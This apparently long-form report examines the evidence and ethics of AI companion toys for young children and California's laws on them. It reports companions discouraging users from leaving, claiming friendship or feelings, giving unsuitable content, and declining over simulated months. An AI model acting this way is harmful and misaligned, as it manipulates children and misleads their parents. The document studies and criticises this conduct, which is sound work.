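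*Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* reports a survey that questioned 3,843 adolescents, about 13 years old on average, twice. Mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later problems. The paper describes this as a long-term effect in one direction, which ran partly through the wish to escape and the wish for company. Dependence on AI includes leaning on it for homework, so the survey did not specifically measure friendship with a machine. Two rounds of questions also cannot separate lasting differences between teenagers from changes within one teenager, a problem that Sharan and colleagues had to solve with their five waves of Cozmo data.

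Support from a chatbot may both ease and deepen loneliness, and the two effects may partly cancel out. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* followed students through three waves. It tested the hypothesis that this support comforts lonely students but also makes dealing with people more uncomfortable, which leaves them lonelier later. It found small effects in both directions and makes no claim about causes.

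### A year of adults and chatbots

The best long-term study of AI companionship followed adults. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the 2,149 participants averaged 40 years old and that 979 of them answered all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot for social purposes, including regular chats and advice on life decisions.

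The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they asked a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months after that. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots, but using chatbots did not reliably make them feel less connected. Chatbots may affect a passing feeling of isolation without changing a person's actual relationships, or a year may be too short to see those relationships change. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

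Other studies of existing users reach similar conclusions and have the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, which is the displacement that critics of AI toys fear. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users, from a year before they first mentioned the chatbot to a year after. Their posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar users. The comparison was careful, but someone who downloads Replika in the week of a divorce will write sadder posts afterwards whatever the chatbot does, and matching users on their earlier posts would not account for that.

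Random assignment deals with reverse causation because people's loneliness doesn't affect which group they are put in. In a four-week trial, researchers assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot, some typed and some with a neutral or engaging voice, and to personal or impersonal topics. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time with real people or emotional dependence. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all three, but researchers hadn't assigned them to use it more, so heavier use may have been a cause or a result of these problems. De Freitas adds that everyone in the trial had some kind of AI, so it could not show whether having none would have been better.

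In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found that, after 21 days, a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. Participants who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a bigger effect on their relationships with family and friends. That effect could be real, or these participants could be more inclined to perceive one.

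A chatbot's effect also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment with first-year students at a Canadian university. The chatbot seemed to ease low moods but did less for loneliness than messages from an unfamiliar fellow student. Li, one of the researchers, suspects that students also need the chance to look after someone, which a chatbot can't offer. De Freitas raises a simpler explanation, that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person.

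### Why adults are a poor stand-in

Adults who use chatbots have already learned to talk, make friends and settle quarrels. A four-year-old who spends the same hours with a toy may miss practice in skills she hasn't learned yet, which could do more lasting harm than an adult's loneliness. She might also gain more, because a child with few words has more to learn from a patient talker. The adult studies can't show whether the toy would harm or help her, because they looked at loneliness and none of them measured a skill that was still developing.

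Adults choose and pay for their own chatbots and can hide them, while a small child has a talking toy because a parent bought it, and the parent can take it away. Adults also bring expectations. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people who already had an AI companion a plain new chatbot to talk to once a week. By the third week, participants saw it much as they saw their own companion. A preschooler with her first talking toy has no earlier AI companion to compare it to, though she may be used to a teddy bear and an Alexa.

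Some patterns may transfer to children better than the averages do. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who turned to AI for emotional support. If something similar holds for children, a trial that reported only average effects could miss harm to the few who have nobody to play with. This possibility is only a reason to look for such harm.

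### Simulated children

One team has tried to get around the shortage of child participants by simulating them. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play users aged three to 29, with six other models as their companions. For ages three to six, the companion was a friendly assistant called Bobo. Each simulated user had a background, a memory of past days and scores from 0 to 1 for states such as separation anxiety, which another program adjusted by at most 0.2 every evening. The study simulated 432 relationships of 30 days each, or 12,960 days in total.

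Another model then graded the companion's behaviour each day from 0 to 4. If a child asks whether the toy is hungry, the toy scores 1 if it thanks her for the delicious hamburger, and 3 if it thanks her but explains that it runs on electricity. On 100 sample episodes, the model's grades agreed substantially with those of three human experts.

The companions scored 2.9 on average with simulated children aged 3 to 6, and about 3.2 with those aged 7 to 18. Their worst scores with the youngest children were for presenting themselves as an authority and for failing to correct the idea that they were alive. Their behaviour also often got worse with time. After 30 days, depending on the model, only 38% to 56% of the relationships still had an average grade at least as good as on the first day. Shen and colleagues conclude that testers need about 20 days of conversation to see the full risk, and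 that short tests make companions look safer than they are.

The decline is less steep than it sounds. A companion that scores a 4 on the first day falls below its starting point as soon as it scores a 3, and it can never recover because no later grade can exceed 4. Still, the general lesson is useful to anyone who tests toys, and it causes children no distress.

But the simulation measured what the companions said, and it can't show what happens to a child who hears it. The simulated child's growing dependence comes from the designers' assumptions about children and those built into the language model. Experts helped choose models that talked plausibly for each age, but the team describes no comparison with the conversations of real three-year-olds. Shen and colleagues themselves present the method as a way to compare and audit products.

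### How many children it would take

A decisive study would be a randomised trial, and we can estimate roughly how big it would need to be. Researchers usually state effect sizes in standard deviations. On a vocabulary test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.2 is an average difference of three points between children with a companion and children without one.

Chance will also produce small differences between any two groups, and these shrink as the groups grow. For a trial with an 80% probability of detecting a true effect of size *d*, using the conventional 5% threshold for ruling out chance, each group needs

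*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, halving the effect quadruples the number of children needed. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 392 children in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570.

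Any true effect may well be small. *Associations of smartphone use duration and loneliness with depressive symptoms* notes that studies following adolescents over time generally find that screen time has small effects on problems such as anxiety and low mood. Talking toys differ from phones, but a researcher who planned a study around an effect size of 0.5 would run a large risk of enrolling too few children to detect the true effect.

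Those numbers also assume that every child stays in the study and uses the toy, but some won't. If 30% of families leave, researchers have to recruit about 43% more, because only 70% of those who join will finish. More than half of Folk and Dunn's adults missed at least one survey in a single year, so a 30% loss over several years is optimistic. Slightly under 30% of children kept playing steadily with Cozmo. If the same share keep using the toy, and it affects only them, the average effect across the whole group is less than a third of the effect on those children. The table shows the two problems separately.

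| True effect | Children per group | If 30% of families leave | If only 30% keep using the toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 90 | 700 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 560 | 4,360 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 | 17,400 |

The study of Green had 17 children, and the autism study had nine with complete scores. Studies that small can detect only very large effects, so a null result from them is very weak evidence that there is no effect.

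Researchers can reduce the number of children they need by testing each child before the toy arrives. If children's first and last scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score cuts the number needed from 392 to about 200. Researchers could also recruit only children who are likely to keep using a toy, though the result would then apply only to children like them.

### Why nobody has run the trial

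Money is one reason, but a long trial also has problems that money doesn't solve. Parents in the comparison group would have to promise not to buy a talking toy, perhaps until the child starts school, and some would break that promise. About 15% of the American parents in Common Sense Media's poll had already bought one. If 15% of the comparison group did the same, a trial planned for 392 children per group would need about 540. The companion may not stay the same either, because its maker can change the language model overnight or go out of business, as Moxie's did.

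Long-term experiments are also hard to justify ethically. An ethics committee might approve a few weeks with a talking bear, but would hesitate to let researchers give one to a three-year-old for four years to see whether it damages her friendships. Companies can sell the toys without such approval, so children are getting them anyway, and no one is tracking the effects.

Staggered access would be easier to accept. Researchers could recruit, say, 800 families who want a talking toy, give it to a random half now and to the rest in a year. During that year they could fairly compare children who have the toy with children waiting for it, and every family would eventually get one. The Amsterdam project already had part of this design, since it picked most of its Cozmo families at random from those willing. Once the second half get their toys, however, researchers could compare two years of use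 with one, but no longer use with none, and they would miss an effect on friendship that takes five years to appear.

Cohort studies, which follow thousands of children from birth, could run for that long. Some already test children's language and ask parents and teachers about their friendships, so adding questions about companions would cost little. Researchers can use records from before a child got the toy to check whether she was already lonely. They can also compare siblings when only one had a talking toy at four, which removes many of the differences between families. The siblings may still have differed beforehand, since parents may have bought the toy for the child who seemed to need it.

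Researchers following a cohort should ask more than Pew's "ever" question. They should ask how often the child talks to the companion, whether she does it alone and, to test for attachment, whom she goes to when she is hurt. Closures like Moxie's could help too. When a company switches off every unit on the same day, lonely children lose their companions along with everyone else, so what follows can't be the result of which children chose to stop. That would show the effect of losing a companion, though, rather than the effect of having had one.

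The slowest part of such a study would be waiting for the children to grow up. Children who are four now will be ten in 2032, and by then their first toys will no longer be on sale. Researchers would therefore need to record what each toy did, such as whether it remembered the child, how it reacted when she was upset and whether it ever sent her to an adult, so that the results still applied to the toys that had replaced them.

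## What do designers owe to children who may grow fond of their products?

Toy companies have to decide now how a talking toy should answer a sad three-year-old, although research cannot yet show how their choice will affect her in the long run. Roboticists and philosophers argued about such choices well before toys used language models. They disagreed mainly about whether these machines deceive children, and whether the machines would replace the people who should look after them.

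### Does a companion deceive a child?

The dispute took its present shape in 2010, when Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, asked whether parents should leave small children in the care of robots. They did not object to robots as toys or in schools, but they worried that a child might mistake her relationship with a robot for a real one. A girl who makes her toy bear whisper knows that she is doing it. A puppet moves without her help, but she soon sees through the illusion when she is left alone with it. A robot keeps moving and talking when nobody else is in the room, so the illusion can last.

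Sharkey and Sharkey don't think that illusions are wrong in themselves. A drawing that fools the eye is entertaining on paper, but painting it on a road to make drivers crash is indefensible. Similarly, they see no harm in a funfair robot that seems to have a mind. The illusion becomes a harmful deceit when it lures a child into a false relationship or leads parents to overestimate what the robot can do. They later added, in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021), that a maker can deceive people without meaning to.

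Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, reply that companies also design dolls and cuddly toys to win affection, and few people see anything wrong in that. Theatre audiences respond to characters without being fooled, and people can likewise see a robot as both a machine and a character. Prescott and Robillard think ethics should focus more on what happens between a person and a robot than on what kind of thing the robot is. A friendship with a robot would be lopsided, but people value friendships with dogs, which are lopsided too.

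The theatre comparison works only if the audience knows it is watching a play, but the children who thought the robot dinosaur Pleo had feelings said they were not pretending. The comparison with dolls has a similar weakness, since the child makes up everything a doll says. Still, Prescott and Robillard are right that a false belief needn't hurt anyone. Since Sharkey and Sharkey also judge a deception by its consequences, the two sides mostly disagree about how likely harm is, which nobody has measured.

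Sharkey and Sharkey quote the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who took a stricter view that doesn't depend on harm. He argued that people who love a robot pet must delude themselves about it, which breaks a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that makers who encourage the delusion act unethically. This argument is hard to apply to a four-year-old, who has no such duty yet and whose parents may encourage her to believe in Father Christmas.

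A better reason to object is that the company profits from the child's mistake. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) says AI toys prey on the trust that young children need to form relationships with their caregivers. Common Sense Media found that some toys sold as always-available companions limit free use to 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day. A girl who thinks her friend is waiting to talk to her will press her parents hard to pay for more. Parents who play Father Christmas also encourage a false belief, but they make no money from it. It is unfair to profit from a mistake that a child is too young to correct, even if she grows up well.

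### Can a robot stand in for a parent?

Sharkey and Sharkey's second argument draws on attachment theory. Babies form secure attachments to carers who notice what they need and respond promptly and suitably. A child crying over a lost toy needs a different response from a child crying because someone has abused her. A robot might recognise the tears in both cases without knowing their cause. Sharkey and Sharkey concluded that a child left mostly in a robot's care would at best become insecurely attached to it.

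They also cite Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, in which he raised baby monkeys with dummy mothers. The monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy and used it as a secure base, exploring more bravely when it was there. They still grew up rocking and clutching themselves. Monkeys raised with a dummy that swung from the ceiling were less damaged than those raised with a stationary one, and monkeys raised with dogs did better still. This is a warning that a companion can provide comfort without supporting healthy development, but Harlow's monkeys had no real mothers, while most children with a talking toy have a parent nearby.

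The argument depends on how much human care a companion replaces. In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010), a reply to their critics, Sharkey and Sharkey placed themselves in the middle ground. They accept that a couple of hours a day with a robot would probably do no more harm than television, if designers are careful about what the robot may do. But they say nobody knows whether the dangers of near-exclusive care by robots extend in milder form to short daily use. Prescott and Robillard ask critics to explain, step by step, how a robot in the home would leave a child without human care, but they too urge caution where a robot takes over a parent's role.

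Sharkey and Sharkey quote an advertisement for a Hello Kitty robot that called it perfect for anyone without much time to stay with their child. In one customer review, a mother wrote that the robot kept her 18-month-old occupied for hours while she worked. They couldn't verify the review, and other customers were appalled by such comments. According to Rosalsky, Dana Suskind, the surgeon who wrote *Human Raised*, fears that care from people could become a luxury, with families who are short of time and money relying on cheaper artificial substitutes.

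Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, thought Sharkey and Sharkey had exaggerated the danger, but she raised one they had missed. Robots respond more reliably than people do, and some children might come to prefer that and bond less with their parents and friends. She meant reliable responses, not repetitive ones, so the toddlers who grew bored when QRIO became predictable may not count against her. A language model can respond reliably, without getting tired or cross, and still say something new every time.

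### Acting before the evidence is in

In *The Hidden Danger Inside AI Toys for Kids*, Suskind (2025) argues for acting early because rigorous studies take years, and a young child's brain keeps developing in the meantime. Her 2026 book adds the example of one of the first infant formulas, created in the 19th century by the German chemist Justus von Liebig. When a French physician tried it on four newborns, all four died within days.

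The story of the failed infant formula is a good argument for testing a substitute before selling it, but not an argument against substitutes in general, since later formulas have fed millions of babies safely. It is a weaker guide to talking toys, because the formula's failure was obvious within a week, while damage to a child's friendships might take years to show.

Most people accept that the maker of an ordinary toy must show that its parts won't choke a child. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, says there are no comparable safeguards for AI. The maker of an AI toy is also best placed to supply evidence, because it chose the toy's replies, can see how children use it and earns money from each sale. Bryson would leave the responsibility with parents, as with television. She warned that legislators overreact to rare accidents, citing baby walkers, which she said were banned after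 a very small number of parents failed to block off the stairs.

Mistakes are possible in both directions. Withholding a harmless toy might cost a shy child some practice at talking, or a tired parent half an hour's rest. Allowing a harmful one might cost a child skills that are harder to learn later. Suppose *p* is the probability that a toy does lasting harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *B* is what a child gains if the toy is harmless. Withholding it is better on average when

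*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the toy should not be sold once the chance of harm passes 10%. Nobody knows how likely or how large the harm is, so this calculation can't settle whether to ban the toys, but it does show why age matters. Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for children five and under and urges caution from six to twelve, which makes sense if the possible harm is larger for younger children.

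Changing a toy's design is easier to justify than withholding it. If a change costs *c* per child and removes a share *r* of the expected harm, it is worthwhile when

*r* × *p* × *H* > *c*

A maker should delete any line in which a toy begs a child to stay, even if the chance of harm is tiny, because deleting it costs almost nothing. More expensive changes need a stronger justification.

Much of what child-development researchers proposed in 2026 was advice to parents. In Brookings' April 2026 webinar *Raising Young Children in an AI World*, Suskind set out four principles with the initials HOPE: human connection is irreplaceable, parents should own their imperfections, the early years need protection, and technology should enhance people's care without replacing it. The psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek asked developers to work with researchers and make products that are active, engaging, meaningful,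 sociable and joyful.

Some designers may respond by making companions that sometimes disagree. Suskind expects this, but doubts that anyone understands enough about the friction in real relationships to build the right amount into a product.

### What makers say they do

Bryson predicted in her reply that companies, fearing lawsuits, would undersell their robots by calling them toys or monitoring devices and printing warnings on the box. She was partly right, since some AI toys carry a 13+ label, and OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that the first AI products from Mattel, which makes Barbie, would not be for children under 13. But Common Sense Media found that some toys labelled 13+ feature children aged three to eight in their advertising. Companies also market robots as friends, and OPB reports that Miko's tagline presents its robot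 as a "new best friend".

In Common Sense Media's poll, 56% of parents specifically did not want an AI toy to serve as a companion and 22% did, while 70% thought it very or extremely important that the toy help their child learn.

Families can't easily check makers' assurances. The robot maker Miko says that it saves no audio and keeps to the highest standards of online safety, according to Marketplace's *Expect to see more AI toys this shopping season. Are they safe?* (2025). When the reporter asked the robot whether it was recording, it said no. But an opinion article in Common Dreams says that researchers found publicly accessible recordings of tens of thousands of children's conversations with Miko, which is difficult to reconcile with the company's account.

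Outside testers from PIRG revealed that Kumma, a talking bear made by FoloToy, would explain how to light a match and discuss sex at length. FoloToy changed the toy after an internal safety audit, The National (2025) reports.

### Tell the child plainly that it is a machine

A toy could briefly say that it is a machine whenever a child sincerely asks, and parents could say the same when they first switch it on. The Amsterdam experiments suggest that this changes what children of eight or nine believe but reduces their affection little or not at all.

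Showing children how a robot works seems to have less effect. Sharkey and Sharkey describe children who said a robot called Kismet was silent because it was deaf, shy or asleep. The children's view of it didn't seem to change when researchers showed them how it worked. Physical cues may still help a little. Prescott and Robillard cite an experiment in which children were more likely to call the robot Zeno "like a machine" if they saw someone start it by pressing a button on its chest than if it started by remote command.

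Honesty will lose the maker some of the child's trust, and perhaps a few sales. A more serious problem is that a three-year-old may not understand a toy that says "I have no feelings," since it still talks like somebody who does. Nobody has run the Amsterdam experiments with preschoolers. Hirsh-Pasek suggests that adults start early by teaching children to think of AI as a tool, like a radio or a hammer. She would include even Alexa, which plays the music a child asks for but isn't the child's friend. Parents would then share the job, but they can do it only if the maker has been honest with them too.

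### Answer feelings without claiming any

The toy Gabbo answered "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines, which shows how badly a cautious toy can respond. If Nia, who is five, hugs her talking bear and tells it that she loves it, its designers could have it reply more warmly.

The bear might answer, "I love you too! You're my best friend." CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) describes tests in which toys already on sale agreed when testers called them a best friend, and told testers how much they looked forward to their chats. Nia would probably be delighted, but she may think the bear misses her when she goes to the park. If she asks whether it was lonely, the bear must invent another feeling or take back the first. A father who speaks for a teddy can drop the voice as soon as his daughter looks worried, but a toy may not notice that she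 is worried.

The second reply adapts a suggestion Jenny Gibson made to Dezeen: "That's so sweet! I'm a toy, so I don't have feelings like yours, but you can hug me. Who else do you like to hug?" It accepts Nia's affection, is truthful, and turns her towards people with a final question that wasn't in Gibson's version. Nia might take the reply as a rejection, or she might shrug and squeeze the bear harder. Researchers trying it with families could watch whether the child carries on playing, goes quiet or turns to a parent. They would also be testing the warm but truthful voice that Kim and colleagues left out of their experiment.

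The second reply is better unless Nia is clearly playing a game. If she is pretending to be the mother and the bear is her baby, a speech about toys and feelings would spoil the game, and the bear could say goodnight to its mummy instead.

A toy's response to a sad child should be simpler. It can say that it heard her, that being sad is hard, and that she should tell a grown-up she trusts. It shouldn't try to work out why she is sad, for the reasons Sharkey and Sharkey give. The University of Cambridge team proposes limits on toys encouraging children to befriend or confide in them.

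Parents may tire of a toy that sends their child to them over every small upset, but the harder case is a child who is sad because of something a parent did. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a child may believe she is talking to a robot in confidence, and that the robot might report to her parents what she said about them. Grem and Bondu, two toys that Common Sense Media tested, keep written transcripts. A toy should therefore suggest several adults the child could talk to, including a teacher or grandparent, and tell her if someone at home can read what she says.

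### Let the child leave

Two of the toys PIRG tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go, according to FlowingData (2025). Marketplace reports that Miko expressed sadness when a PIRG tester stopped playing with it. Klein reports that lines from Miko such as "please don't go!" also came up at a US Senate hearing.

Researchers have studied chatbots' attempts to keep users from leaving most closely in apps used by older people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to play a user who, after four exchanges, said an ordinary goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The study collected 200 replies from each of six apps and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, including implying that the user's departure hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye. It shows how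 easily a designer could produce such replies in a toy, but not how often toys give them to children.

A well-designed toy would accept any form of goodbye, finish the story it was telling, and stop. It would not reward a child for coming back every day or talking for longer. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions show "secure, non-needy attachment", though this is a loose use of "attachment", since no machine seeks a child for safety.

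The duty to let children move on from a toy may cost a company money, because it will sell fewer subscriptions. *Beyond the Engagement Trap*, from the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, describes early evidence that products built on developmental principles hold children's interest longer. If so, the loss is smaller than it looks, but the center is arguing for such products.

A toy that sounds hurt when a child stops playing makes her feel responsible for a feeling it doesn't have, unlike a real friend who groans when she has to go home. It would be silly to ban suspense, though, because a cliffhanger makes her curious, and good storytellers use them too. Rewards are harder to judge. A reading robot that praises ten minutes' practice each day may be doing what a parent wants, so a sensible rule would let it reward the reading but not the time spent with the robot.

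### Leave room for pretence and for other children

Gibson told Dezeen that designers should ask how a child would play with the toy alongside a parent or sibling, and whether it encourages different kinds of play. For a talking toy, that means accepting the imaginary gift, letting the child decide what happens next, and staying quiet while two children argue about the rules. The Cambridge films are the main evidence that current toys do this badly. Susan Linn, in Common Dreams, recalls children wishing their toys would say the words the children imagined for them, which a toy that invents its own lines doesn't do.

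Designers can give children more say by letting them shape the character. In the ToyTalk program, Xiao and colleagues gave children controls for how confident, transparent, formal and assertive their toy should be. A company that copied the idea would have to decide whether a child may turn transparency down, since that could conflict with the first duty. The controls also couldn't fully determine how the character behaved. A cheaper option is a switch that turns the voice off and leaves an ordinary stuffed animal.

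Group play may require the toy to tell several voices apart, which could mean analysing the voices of siblings and visiting friends whose parents never agreed to it. Makers could avoid this by designing games that don't depend on who is speaking, such as a story that anyone in the room can add a line to. Oh and colleagues mention systems that give parents ideas for playing with their preschool children, which leaves the play itself to the family.

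A toy that is better at make-believe could also displace more of a child's play with other children, and the risk would be greatest if the toy played well only with one child alone. Makers who improve a toy's make-believe should therefore improve its group play at the same time.

### Plan for the end

Suskind told The Hechinger Report that children's distress at the Moxie shutdown was completely avoidable. Most toy designers don't expect their company to fail, but children can also lose a toy for more ordinary reasons. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* lists a lost Wi-Fi connection, a closed company and a child outgrowing the device as ways a "friend" could vanish overnight.

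A maker could build a basic mode that works without a server, as Luka did, so that the toy can still play songs or read stories. The maker could also promise several months' notice before a shutdown and give parents a short, truthful explanation to read to their child. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends preserving the shared history when a company upgrades a product, and opposes deliberately weakening older models to make attached users buy new ones.

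The work has to happen before the first sale, because a bankrupt company can't pay for it. Setting aside the money would raise the price of every toy and would burden small firms most. Keeping memories for years also conflicts with privacy, and 42% of parents in Common Sense Media's poll wanted AI toys to save no data. Parents should be able to choose whether to keep or delete the memories.

Some people would say that losing a toy is an ordinary part of growing up, and that keeping a companion going could prolong a dependence a child is ready to leave behind. That is a reason to let the family decide when the toy stops. Children do learn from the death of a pet, but that doesn't mean a company should be able to shut down every child's companion on the same day.

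### Test for months before claiming benefits

A company that makes a toy for four-year-olds should watch four-year-olds use it at home, long enough for the novelty to wear off, before selling it. The Cambridge team urges manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release. Suskind also asks for independent safety tests and labels showing which stage of development a toy suits.

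Such labels would need better guidance than designers now have. The Digital Wellness Lab's *AI in Early Childhood*, an account of a workshop held in July 2025, found that most recommendations treat everyone from birth to 17 as one group. Common Sense Media set its test accounts to ages from 6 to 13, although the toys' advertising featured children as young as three.

Parents are unlikely to catch every problem. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' responses in its tests unsuitable for children, while 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said that a toy had said something inappropriate. The figures aren't directly comparable because the testers sometimes raised difficult subjects on purpose. But another 33% of those parents weren't sure whether one had, which suggests that many of them don't hear most of what the toy says.

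Evidence of benefits is even scarcer. In the Brookings webinar, Isabelle Hau of Stanford said that her team had found only 22 studies worldwide, across all age groups, that tested the causal effects of AI in education. Most were small. She called for long-term studies and larger causal studies to start immediately.

George Looker, who runs the early years charity Babyzone, would go further. He told the University of Cambridge that companies should market these toys to parents only where robust evidence exists. On today's evidence, that would take nearly all of them off the market. It would also favour the largest companies, since few others could afford long trials. And a new language model could make the results out of date before a trial ended.

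A more practical rule would base the evidence required on what the maker claims. Any AI toy would need some weeks of testing at home to show that it ends conversations properly, handles sadness safely and doesn't get worse as it learns about the child. A maker that advertises better vocabulary or more empathy would also have to show that children who used the toy for months gained more than similar children who didn't. A company that couldn't afford the second test could still sell the toy if it dropped those claims.

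## Which of these duties are now law?

California and China have written the most detailed rules for artificial companions. Lawmakers in both places were responding mainly to chatbots on phones and computers, so it is unclear how their rules apply to a talking bear sold for a three-year-old. The law that affects such toys most is a Californian ban on them, which will probably take effect on 1 January 2027.

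### California's four-year ban on talking toys

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, SB 867, forbids making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot until 1 January 2031. The final text gives no start date (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 867*). Most bills signed in California take effect on 1 January of the next year, according to GovBuddy's page on another of the new laws (2026, *SB 1119*), so shops could probably still sell the toys for Christmas 2026.

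The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that holds humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. A toy is a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. The ban would almost certainly cover Gabbo, the soft toy in the Cambridge films, but it would not cover Cozmo, which cannot talk. A 13+ label does not exempt a toy, because the ban includes toys for 13- to 15-year-olds. The word "marketed" matters because a toy's advertising can show whom it is really for. An earlier version covered only products that the manufacturer designed or intended for children's play, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026).

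A talking cartoon character on a tablet is not a physical toy, so the ban doesn't cover it. A smart speaker is also exempt, as long as it neither sustains a relationship with the user nor gives replies likely to stir emotions. Alexa may lose this exemption as it gets better at conversation and remembers more. If a toy maker removed its bear's memory and sold the bear as a talking encyclopedia, a court would have to decide whether it could still meet a child's social needs.

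The law relies on lawsuits for enforcement and sets up no inspections. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of actual losses or $1,000 per violation. A parent who is only worried that a child is too attached to a toy would probably have no case. Families who already own such a toy can keep it, because the ban on possession applies only to people who intend to sell or exchange it.

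### The argument over the ban

State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, argues that parents rely on consumer safety laws to keep toys safe and that those laws need time to catch up, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and the Assembly passed it 74 to 1. The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now, told the Assembly committee that research and safeguards had not kept pace with the toys. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that companies should not use children as a "testing ground".

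Much of the evidence they gave concerns older children and adults. Padilla cited the death of a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed a romantic relationship with a chatbot. The paediatricians cited a survey in which 33% of young people had used AI companions for social interaction, and studies linking heavy chatbot use with loneliness. None of this evidence involved toys or preschoolers. The best evidence about the toys came from PIRG's tests, which found unsuitable talk, but R.J. Cross of PIRG regards that problem as fixable. The case for a four-year pause therefore has to rest on the effects of the relationship itself.

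The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, told the committee that the definition of a toy could cover products that are not mainly toys, and that unclear rules encourage lawsuits. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew that a product broke the law. Neither objection concerns whether the toys are good for children. Legislators later limited the definition to physical products for children under 16, rather than under 18, but did not add the word "knowingly".

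SB 867 does not fund or require any research. If nobody studies the toys before 2031, legislators will face the same question then with little new evidence about long-term effects.

### Rules for the chatbot inside

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. New York already had one, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's as the first with protections tailored to minors.

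*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires the operator of a companion chatbot to have a plan for responding to talk of suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours of continuous use, it must suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable measures against sexual content. Injured people can sue on terms later reused in SB 867.

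SB 243 appears to cover a talking bear, and a company that advertises one for four-year-olds could hardly claim not to know that children use it. The law requires a reminder at least every three hours during continuous use that the companion is "artificially generated", but few four-year-olds talk to a bear for that long, and the reminder would mean little to them.

The newer law, SB 1119, goes much further. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Its main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and cover children up to 17. Unless a parent changes the settings, a companion chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send notifications, and a child may use it for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. The memory rule has a partial exception for those aged 16 and over. Being remembered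 helped sustain children's closeness to the robot Hero, so turning memory off by default may make some bonds fade sooner.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to feel emotions, suggesting that the child needs to come back often, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The chatbot may not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support. It is less clear whether a toy may call itself a child's best friend, because the law bars only claims to understand the child through a special relationship. The list makes no exception for make-believe. A toy bear that says it is scared of the dragon under the table may be claiming an emotion, although a court could well decide that "reasonable measures" don't require operators to prevent this kind of play.

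SB 867 will stop sales of new talking toys in California, but Adam's Law should still protect children who already have one, because the company that runs the toy's chatbot still makes it available to them.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors. It sets no later date for that deletion, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin. During those six months, operators must still have a suicide plan and disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human, but they will apparently no longer have to remind children to take breaks.

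Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of Adam's Law and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue too, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Late amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue, according to a Politico report cited by Gizmodo.

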